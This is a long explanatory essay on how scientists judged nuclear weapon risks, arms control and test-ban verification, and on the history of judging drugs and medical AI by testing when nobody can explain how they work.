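Physicists had worked out how a nuclear chain reaction would proceed before anyone built a bomb. Their record of predicting the weapons' effects on the rest of the world is more mixed. They correctly calculated that a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. But in 1954 a hydrogen bomb proved more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout landed on islands that forecasters had thought safe. For almost four decades after the first bomb, hardly anyone asked what smoke from burning cities might do to the climate.

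### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The first atomic bombs split heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, but they repel each other, so they have to be extremely hot to collide hard enough. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the air around it, the reaction could spread across the planet.

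Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss with the physicist Arthur Compton whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed more experiments to rule it out. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Instead, the physicists had an estimate by Hans Bethe, the head of the theory division, that the bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure required.

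Teller had also put a colleague, Emil Konopinski, on the problem. In the 1991 interview on which Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* is based, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown that ignition was "incredibly impossible". Teller sounded less sure in October 1945. He wrote that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts. But he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make its risks look small by comparison.

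Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after Trinity. Their reasoning was probably similar to what people had relied on before the test.

The report compares how fast hot air gains and loses energy. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses it when electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The burning can spread only if the gain is greater than the loss. The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, so ignition would require a safety factor below 1.

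Since they had no measurements of the fusion rate, they deliberately assumed one that was too high. They supposed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most favourable outcome. On these assumptions, each nitrogen nucleus gains energy at a rate of

0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond

where T is the temperature of the nuclei, also in MeV. At a temperature of 10 MeV, which is over 100 billion degrees, the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond. The safety factor falls to its lowest value, about 1.6, at around this temperature, so the loss is about 2.1 MeV per microsecond and the air still cools down. The report calls this fall in the safety factor the "only disquieting feature" of the result.

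A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is far larger. A fission bomb would have to split roughly 1,500 kg of material and put all the energy into the air to bring even 1,000 cubic metres of it to 10 MeV. The Trinity bomb split little more than 1 kg. In a larger volume of air, the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

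This method let the physicists be confident about a reaction nobody had measured, because they needed to know only that its real rate could not exceed the one they had assumed. In the early 1950s, experimenters at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the reaction without being told why anyone was interested. Wiescher and Langanke report that it was less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

A worst-case assumption protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. Earlier in 1946, before a planned underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman complained that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what may happen in new territory. He admitted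 that he was no expert in nuclear physics, and he was wrong to fear that the water might ignite, but later tests in the same islands showed that his general point was sound.

### Castle Bravo's missing megatons

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives its predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and its actual yield as 15. Castle Bravo is still the largest American nuclear test.

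The usual explanation concerns the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Neutrons turn lithium-6, the lighter form of lithium, into tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

²H + ³H → ⁴He + n

About 60% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly expected to do almost nothing. But the neutrons from the second reaction move fast enough to split lithium-7 as well:

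⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This produces extra tritium and releases a neutron, which can make more tritium or split uranium in the bomb's casing. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive explains the error this way, as does the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Castle Bravo at 60* (2014). Wellerstein takes the error as a sign of how shaky the designers' knowledge still was.

People often cite lithium-7 as a classic case of experts missing something basic, but that story may be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say it is false that the designers failed to account properly for lithium-7. Everyone agrees that lithium-7 can produce tritium, but whether the designers overlooked this is disputed. The exact reason for the miscalculation remains classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear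 Test* (2014), so outsiders can't settle the question.

The designers had also allowed for error. As Kunkle and Ristvet explain in *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history for the US defence department, Los Alamos had sent the test's scientific leaders both a best estimate and an upper limit, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within that limit. The task force used the best estimate to protect equipment and the upper limit to protect people. William Ogle, who ran the scientific side, used an even higher figure to decide how far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved lives.

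### A forecast with the wrong cloud

Fallout is radioactive debris that comes back down after an explosion. A bomb set off on the ground produces far more of it than one set off high in the air, because the fireball sucks up soil and coats it with radioactive material. The Bravo bomb stood on a coral reef. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) calls this the worst possible place, because coral breaks easily into pieces large enough to fall quickly.

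The forecasters expected the cloud to rise well into the stratosphere, the calm layer that begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics. They thought fine debris would stay there, as dust from the Krakatoa volcano had in 1883, until it had lost most of its radioactivity. So they based the forecast on the part of the cloud below the stratosphere, which they treated as a column 15 miles wide.

After the 10.4-megaton Mike test in 1952, monitoring teams could account for only about 5% of the debris, and it seemed reasonable to think that the rest was still in the stratosphere. But Wellerstein points out that the wind had carried most of Mike's fallout north over open sea, while the teams had mapped only what went south, which partly explains why they found so little.

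The forecasters added safety margins for Bravo. They counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included smaller particles than before, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. When a weather officer suggested that wind direction mattered less with such large bombs, the task force kept its wind rule. But debris falling from 60,000 feet at the usual 5,000 feet an hour would take 12 hours to land, and the forecasters assumed it would no longer be dangerous by then.

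Bravo threw about ten million tons of coral into the air. Within ten minutes the top of the cloud was 75 miles across, and grains as large as half a millimetre were falling out of it. Dangerous fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. The forecasters' margins didn't help, because each margin adjusted a number in a model that assumed the debris would come from the wrong part of the cloud.

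Konopinski's group had assumed the worst about the fusion rate, which was what they knew least about. The fallout forecasters were least sure what would happen to debris in the stratosphere, but they assumed something close to the best case. In the worst case, all of the debris would have come down within hours. Assuming that might have forced the task force to evacuate the nearby atolls, as it had evacuated one before Mike. In 1954 the planners were trying to avoid evacuations, partly because of budget cuts.

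Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had shifted. Wellerstein repeated this explanation in 2014, but Kunkle and Ristvet make a strong case against it. The important winds were within about 10 degrees of the forecast, a normal error. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the task force, but they blame a bad model, which hardly makes the task force look better than a shift in the wind would.

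The claim that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield is also plausible. Union, a 7-megaton test later in the series, made a cloud nearly as high as Bravo's. It gave Rongelap only about a fiftieth as much radiation, but it exploded on a barge over deep water and so lifted less coral. The comparison therefore can't show how badly a 6-megaton Bravo would have contaminated the islands.

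### The people under the cloud

An automatic radiation monitor on Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station, reached the top of its scale on the afternoon of the test. Commanders apparently took this reading as the actual level, although it could have been much higher. Orders for survey flights then sat in a ship's radio room for about 12 hours. A destroyer began to evacuate Rongelap on the morning of 3 March, two days after the explosion.

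The 64 people on Rongelap had each received about 130 roentgens of radiation, according to an estimate made that spring. The task force's limit for its own staff was 3.9. Many of the islanders lost hair and developed burns where fallout had stuck to their skin. Officials had told the island's leaders that there would be tests but not what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns himself and told people not to drink the water. Doctors advised against any further exposure for at least 12 years, but the US government took the islanders home after three. Many of those exposed as children later developed thyroid tumours, and in 1985 the community left the atoll again because it feared contamination.

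On Utirik, further east, 154 people received about 17 roentgens. The navy evacuated them on 4 March, doctors found no immediate illness, and the islanders returned home in June. The roughly 400 people on Ailuk were not evacuated, although ships were available. Commanders expected them to receive nearly 20 roentgens over their lifetimes, about five times the staff limit, but judged this too little to cause medical problems. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that leaving them there may have been a mistake.

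The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, with 23 men on board. The boat was outside the official danger area, by 14 miles according to the National Security Archive or about 25 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. Being outside the area did not guarantee safety, since the US had drawn it mainly to keep out spies. All of the crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Some American doctors blamed his treatment, which included dozens of transfusions, and the cause of his death is still in dispute. But the Japanese doctors had needed to know what was in the ash to treat the crew, and American specialists, who understood the bomb best, had refused for security reasons to tell them.

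The US government paid Japan $2 million in compensation, and the international outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

### Smoke from burning cities

Before the 1952 Mike test, the US Air Force officer Norair Lulejian and an astronomer studied whether a huge explosion could throw up enough dust to cool the Earth, and found no appreciable chance of it. Kunkle and Ristvet call this the first description of nuclear winter, but the later theory is mainly about smoke from burning cities. No number of tests at Bikini could have shown that effect, because a bomb on a coral reef doesn't start a city fire.

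War planners had little reason to think about smoke, because they mostly left fire out of their calculations. They knew that Hamburg and Hiroshima had burned, but the political scientist Lynn Eden has shown that for decades they estimated damage from blast alone, since blast seemed predictable and fire didn't.

In 1982 Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, and John Birks pointed out that the fires after a nuclear war could produce enough smoke to darken the sky. The following year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled how the smoke might affect the climate. Sunlight warms the soot, and the warm air carries it above the rain clouds that would otherwise wash it out. The soot then blocks sunlight from the ground. In their main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15 and −25 °C.

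The nuclear winter model that Carl Sagan and his colleagues published in 1983 treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to supply heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much less cooling, closer to autumn than winter. Sagan's credibility suffered again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of Asia. Most of that smoke stayed low, and rain soon washed it out.

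Alan Robock and colleagues returned to the question of nuclear winter in 2007, using newer climate models, and found that soot could stay in the stratosphere for years. A 2022 study estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after a large one between India and Pakistan. These figures depend on how much of each city burns, how much soot the fires make and how high it rises. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos researchers had assumed too little fuel on the ground. Better knowledge of how bombs work would do little to resolve this disagreement, which is about fires and weather.

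The physicists worried early about igniting the air but missed the smoke, perhaps because only the first problem was in their own field. Teller raised the possibility that nitrogen in the air would fuse three years before there was a bomb to test. Estimating the soot from a burning city was work for chemists and fire experts, who had no part in designing the weapons and little say in the war plans. Fallout was a different kind of mistake, because the task force did ask where it would go but trusted an answer based on very little data.

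Nobody can test the theory of nuclear winter directly because the experiment would itself do the harm, as Anders said of bomb tests. Researchers have to learn from smaller fires. In 2017, smoke from wildfires in British Columbia rose to about 23 km over two months as sunlight warmed its soot. This supports one step of the theory, but it doesn't show how much soot a burning city would send up.

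## What did governments need to know to limit nuclear weapons?

Governments began limiting nuclear weapons long before anyone asked whether smoke from burning cities could change the climate. Their agreements have depended mostly on things that outsiders can detect or count, such as uranium, plutonium, explosions and missiles. Nobody has had equally good evidence about whether the threat of retaliation prevents war, or about how close accidents have come to starting one.

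### Uranium as the thing to control

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants, including Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, based its plan on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also be turned into bomb material, but only by someone who already has a fair amount of uranium.

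The consultants admitted that physicists did not adequately understand the forces inside a nucleus, but said they knew enough about how those forces behave. They also thought people might never learn to reproduce the conditions in which the Sun fuses hydrogen. Less than seven years later, the Mike test released a huge amount of fusion energy. But Mike needed a fission bomb to set it off, so uranium was still the right material to control.

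At first the consultants hoped to outlaw bombs and send out inspectors. They gave this up because making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve nearly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors who knew as much as its operators. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority should own all the uranium mines and run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. A mine opened by anyone else would then be a "red light", whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would have much less to find out. The authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, so that it would know what kinds of factory to look for.

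The plan also relied on "denaturing", mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still work in a reactor, but no known method could make an effective bomb from the mixture itself, and ordinary chemistry couldn't separate the two isotopes. The consultants thought countries could run reactors on this fuel with little supervision. If a country seized the fuel, it might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

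The public expected too much of denaturing, and in April the State Department (1946) released a correction by twelve scientists from the bomb project. They said that denaturing could not provide safety by itself and that in some cases it would only make a bomb weaker. A country that already had a separation plant might need only months to reverse it.

The idea of denaturing was sound for uranium, and inspectors still treat uranium with less than 20% of the isotope U-235 as much less dangerous. It was largely a mistake for plutonium. The added isotope, plutonium-240, gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, but designers learned to work around this. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with what officials later called reactor-grade plutonium. Denaturing had depended partly on what bomb designers had not yet learned to do, unlike uranium's role, which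 depended on physics and hasn't changed.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying all atomic bombs before working out controls. Acheson's committee had noted that its plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to foreign geologists while the United States kept the only bombs. That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them.

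Lack of understanding had little to do with this. Soviet leaders had spies in the American project and their own bomb programme, and they understood the proposal well enough to see what they would have to give up. Barnard and colleagues had called national rivalry the heart of the difficulty.

American officials misjudged how long their monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. A government that expected to lose its monopoly in three years might have offered better terms, though Stalin might have refused those too. Congress chose to rely on secrecy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that secrecy failed to stop the spread of the bomb and may have sped up the arms race.

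### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Fallout from tests such as Castle Bravo turned public attention from the bombs to testing. A test ban would need a way to detect violations. Explosions in the air produce detectable sound, radio signals and radioactive debris, but a deep underground explosion may send out only seismic waves.

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at any distant seismograph first moves up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other. Each block pushes on the rock in front of it and pulls on the rock behind, so the ground first moves up in some places and down in others. A clear downward first movement at even one station means an earthquake. If every station records an upward first movement, the event may be an explosion, or it may be an earthquake with no station where the ground first moved down. When the signal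 is weak, the ground's ordinary trembling hides the first movement.

In July 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring system would need. They had little evidence to go on, as *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains. Only one fully contained underground nuclear test had taken place, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada the year before. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismographs had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles (about 400 km) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska, but that record contained many signals of about the same size from the same day.

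The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650, since at least five stations had to get a clear reading of the first movement. William Penney, head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, enough to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, and the experts settled on this. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the CIA's account of the talks, reports that the Soviet scientists tended to argue from simple theory and the Americans from data. One Soviet Nobel laureate suggested that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

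The experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, inspectors would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one. They would have looked for recently used tunnels and might have had to drill hundreds of feet for radioactive rock.

New American tests in Nevada that October produced weaker signals than people had expected from the Rainier test, so more earthquakes would look like a five-kiloton bomb. Time reported that Soviet negotiators refused for months even to listen to the new evidence. They had accepted the network and suspected that the Americans wanted to back out of the agreement.

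Then the physicist Albert Latter proposed a way to muffle an explosion. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to break the rock, so it flexes and springs back. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300. When American scientists tried it in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, they measured a factor of about 70, which would make a five-kiloton explosion produce roughly the same signal as a 70-ton one. But hiding five kilotons this way would require a cavity about 85 metres across, and a government would also have to conceal the excavation.

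American scientists also looked for ways to detect weaker seismic signals. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, one option was to put about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. Adding their records together strengthens the distant signal, which every instrument picks up, while random noise partly cancels out. If the noise at each instrument were independent, ten times as many instruments would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The panel expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5, presumably because neighbouring instruments pick up some of the same noise.

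### How much certainty was enough?

By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Nikita Khrushchev was offering three. Neither number came from seismology. Richards and Zavales point out that governments kept asking technical experts whether detection was good enough, which is a political question. A seismologist can estimate how many five-kiloton tests would go unnoticed, but not how many a country should tolerate.

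Monitoring can deter secret nuclear tests without being certain to catch them. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable ban on all tests "a contradiction in terms", because no monitoring can rule out very small ones. That is true of the smallest tests, but few laws could meet a standard of detecting every violation. Suppose monitors had only a 30% chance of catching each secret test. A country that needed ten tests to develop a weapon would have a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of finishing undetected. This calculation assumes that the chance of catching each test is independent of the others, and a country with a reliable way of muffling explosions would do better.

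In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators took ten days to agree on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Each country could watch for violations with its own instruments, and none had to admit inspectors. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

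Those tests also gave seismologists the data they had lacked. They learned to compare the first wave with the slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which are usually much stronger from an earthquake than from an explosion. *Seismic methods for verifying nuclear test bans* lists location, depth and the mix of frequencies as other clues. An event 50 km down is certainly an earthquake, since nobody can place a bomb that deep. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963, even without the Geneva network, which would have made monitoring about ten times better.

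The gap in knowledge that had helped to prevent a complete ban closed within about five years, partly because its discovery led governments to pay for more seismology. But governments didn't agree on a complete ban until 1996. Weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, however well seismographs could detect the tests.

### Counting plutonium by the kilogram

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. This system is much closer to the inspection that Barnard and colleagues rejected than to the international ownership they wanted.

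The IAEA's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of U-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% U-235), and 75 kg of U-235 for less enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics say a skilled designer could make one with less.

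Inspectors check a plant's records much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely zero, because material sticks in pipes and every measurement has some error. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error alone could be 80 kg, or ten "significant quantities" of 8 kg each. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and check more often than once a year. They don't need to know how a bomb works, but someone who did had to tell them that 8 kg was enough to matter.

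Even a perfect count of declared material can't reveal what a country has hidden. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA then sought wider access and the right to test dust for traces of undeclared work. It had already used similar methods in 1992 in North Korea, which said it had separated plutonium only once. As plutonium ages, one of its isotopes turns into americium, so chemists can tell when someone last purified it. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but North Korea still left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

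Inspectors can also lose knowledge they once had. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That is about 264 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By November the agency could no longer say where the uranium was.

### Does deterrence work?

Deterrence is the idea that a country won't launch a nuclear attack if it expects one in return. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence requires very little understanding, because a leader only has to see that a few bombs surviving a first strike could destroy several of the attacker's cities. The usual evidence that deterrence works is that no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949.

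That evidence is weaker than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear war in any year were p, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be (1 − p)⁷⁷. With a yearly risk of 4%, that chance is also about 4%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. With a yearly risk of 1%, it is 46%. The record is also consistent with a 1% risk, which would make a nuclear war within a century more likely than not. The real risk must have varied from year to year, but a formula that allowed for this wouldn't supply the missing data. And nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to see whether the peace would have lasted anyway.

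Near-accidents are another source of evidence, and the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the American nuclear forces for them for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

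Sagan also found that precautions could create new dangers. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could tell them whether it had been attacked or had broken down. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as they would have in a real attack.

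In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He didn't know what was wrong with the system. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Defenders of the safeguards can reply that people caught every one of these errors, and that a leader would still have had to order an attack. This is reassuring only if the remaining safeguards would have worked independently of one another. A crisis can weaken several at once, because it makes a false alarm more believable and leaves less time to check it.

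### Good governing or good luck?

There is a good case that governments succeeded in limiting nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

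Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, came to believe that luck had prevented a nuclear war. In 1992 he learned that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons when some of President Kennedy's advisers, who did not know this, were urging an invasion.

Governments can more credibly claim success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than in avoiding war. Dozens of countries could have built a bomb, and several, including Sweden and South Korea, started work on one and then stopped. Historians can compare their decisions to see what inspections, alliances and pressure contributed. But they have only one Cold War to study, and they can't tell from its peaceful ending how much was due to luck.

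### The treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* gives the treaty's limits as 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, with inspections to check them. Inspectors could count a missile's warheads while covers hid the warheads' design, so they needed to learn very little about the weapons themselves.

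Russia and the United States have no formal limits on their arsenals for the first time since the 1970s, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. Russia offered to keep the old limits for a while, but the United States wants any new agreement to include China. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

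The NPT remains in force, but in May its members failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a review of it. They deadlocked over Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

The 1963 treaty also remains in force, but the complete test ban of 1996 has not taken effect because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* counts 35 so far, with the United States, China and Russia among the nine missing. The treaty's monitoring network is already running, with more than 90% of its 337 planned sites complete. The treaty's organisation has also rehearsed inspections, sending about 250 experts to Namibia to search for signs of an imaginary explosion (Chernenko interviewed its head during the exercise in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*). But it can't carry out a real inspection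 until the treaty takes effect.

This year the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by a supporter of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, describes the seismic data as inconclusive. Inspectors at the site might be able to determine whether China conducted a test, but no one has the right to send them.

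## What can testing show when nobody can explain the mechanism?

Medicines regulators often judge drugs that nobody can fully explain. Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works, but it doesn't require them to explain how. Engineers can also judge software by running it and counting failures, but this becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it without a failure for longer than our species has existed.

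### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or an older treatment. If the trial is large, the two groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. If one group then does much better, the drug is probably the reason, even if nobody knows how it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the 1962 standard for effectiveness to products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, when the law required only evidence of safety. It judged more than 1,000 of the roughly 3,400 products ineffective.

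Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846. Around 1900, researchers noticed that anaesthetics that dissolved better in olive oil were stronger, so for decades most of them thought these drugs worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Experiments in the 1980s pointed to proteins instead, but researchers still don't agree on how acting on those proteins makes a person unconscious. Anaesthetists measure the strength of a gas by its effect on patients, as the concentration at which half of them don't move when a surgeon cuts them. Anaesthesia was the main cause of death in about one in 2,700 operations in a large American study from around 1950, and recent estimates for rich countries are nearer one in 100,000. Much of that improvement came from monitoring patients' breathing and circulation, which doctors did understand.

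Lithium has a similar history. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade gave it to patients with mania in 1949, after it had made guinea pigs placid, probably by mildly poisoning them. Nobody has fully explained why it steadies mood. The helpful dose is close to the poisonous one, so doctors regularly test patients' blood to keep the lithium level within a narrow range.

### The harm that nobody tested for

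Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Its maker had found that very large doses didn't kill mice, and took this as a sign that the drug was unusually safe. Drug companies didn't routinely test their products on pregnant animals at the time. By common estimates, thalidomide caused missing or shortened limbs and other defects in about 10,000 babies, many of whom died.

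At the FDA, Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. She had read that it damaged nerves in adults, and she wanted to know whether it was safe in pregnancy, but she had no evidence yet that it harmed limbs. The disaster helped persuade Congress to pass the 1962 law. But a black-box test can find only the harms that somebody has arranged to look for, in conditions where they appear. A test of effectiveness wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, because it worked well as a sedative. Testing it on pregnant animals might not have been enough either. When researchers later gave it to pregnant rats and mice, most of the litters looked normal, while some breeds of rabbit had deformed young.

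The later history of thalidomide is good evidence against the strong precondition claim. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that patients register and that women who could become pregnant use two methods of contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. More than 100,000 Americans took the drug over the next six years, and published reports on the programme describe no babies with thalidomide defects. In Brazil, where doctors also used it for leprosy but under looser controls, babies were still being born with these defects. Japanese researchers did not find the protein through which thalidomide harms embryos until 2010, so the American limits had worked for years without that knowledge. But the limits depended on knowing precisely who was at risk and when, which doctors had learned from the first disaster.

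### Accuracy or an explanation?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to defend AI systems that make accurate diagnoses without giving reasons. We expect structural engineers to explain why a bridge will stand, and they can because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors usually lack that knowledge and their explanations are often wrong, yet a plausible one can discourage people from testing a treatment. For decades, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. London concluded that where people know little about causes, regulators should care most about a system's accuracy in careful tests and allow it only for the tasks on which it has passed them.

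A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s supports this view. Certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these heartbeats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

A project from the 1990s poses a harder problem for London. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that the data made patients with asthma look low-risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. London replied that the predictions were right about who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake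 would be to use them to answer a different question. That is correct, but someone has to notice that the questions are different. An ordinary accuracy test on other patients from the same hospitals would have missed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had also received the extra care. The researchers noticed it because one of their models was simple enough to read.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that patients benefit from an accurate system only if doctors interpret its output correctly and act on it. London had called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". They reply that a preference for accurate black boxes could also be a lethal prejudice.

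### When unexplained answers pile up

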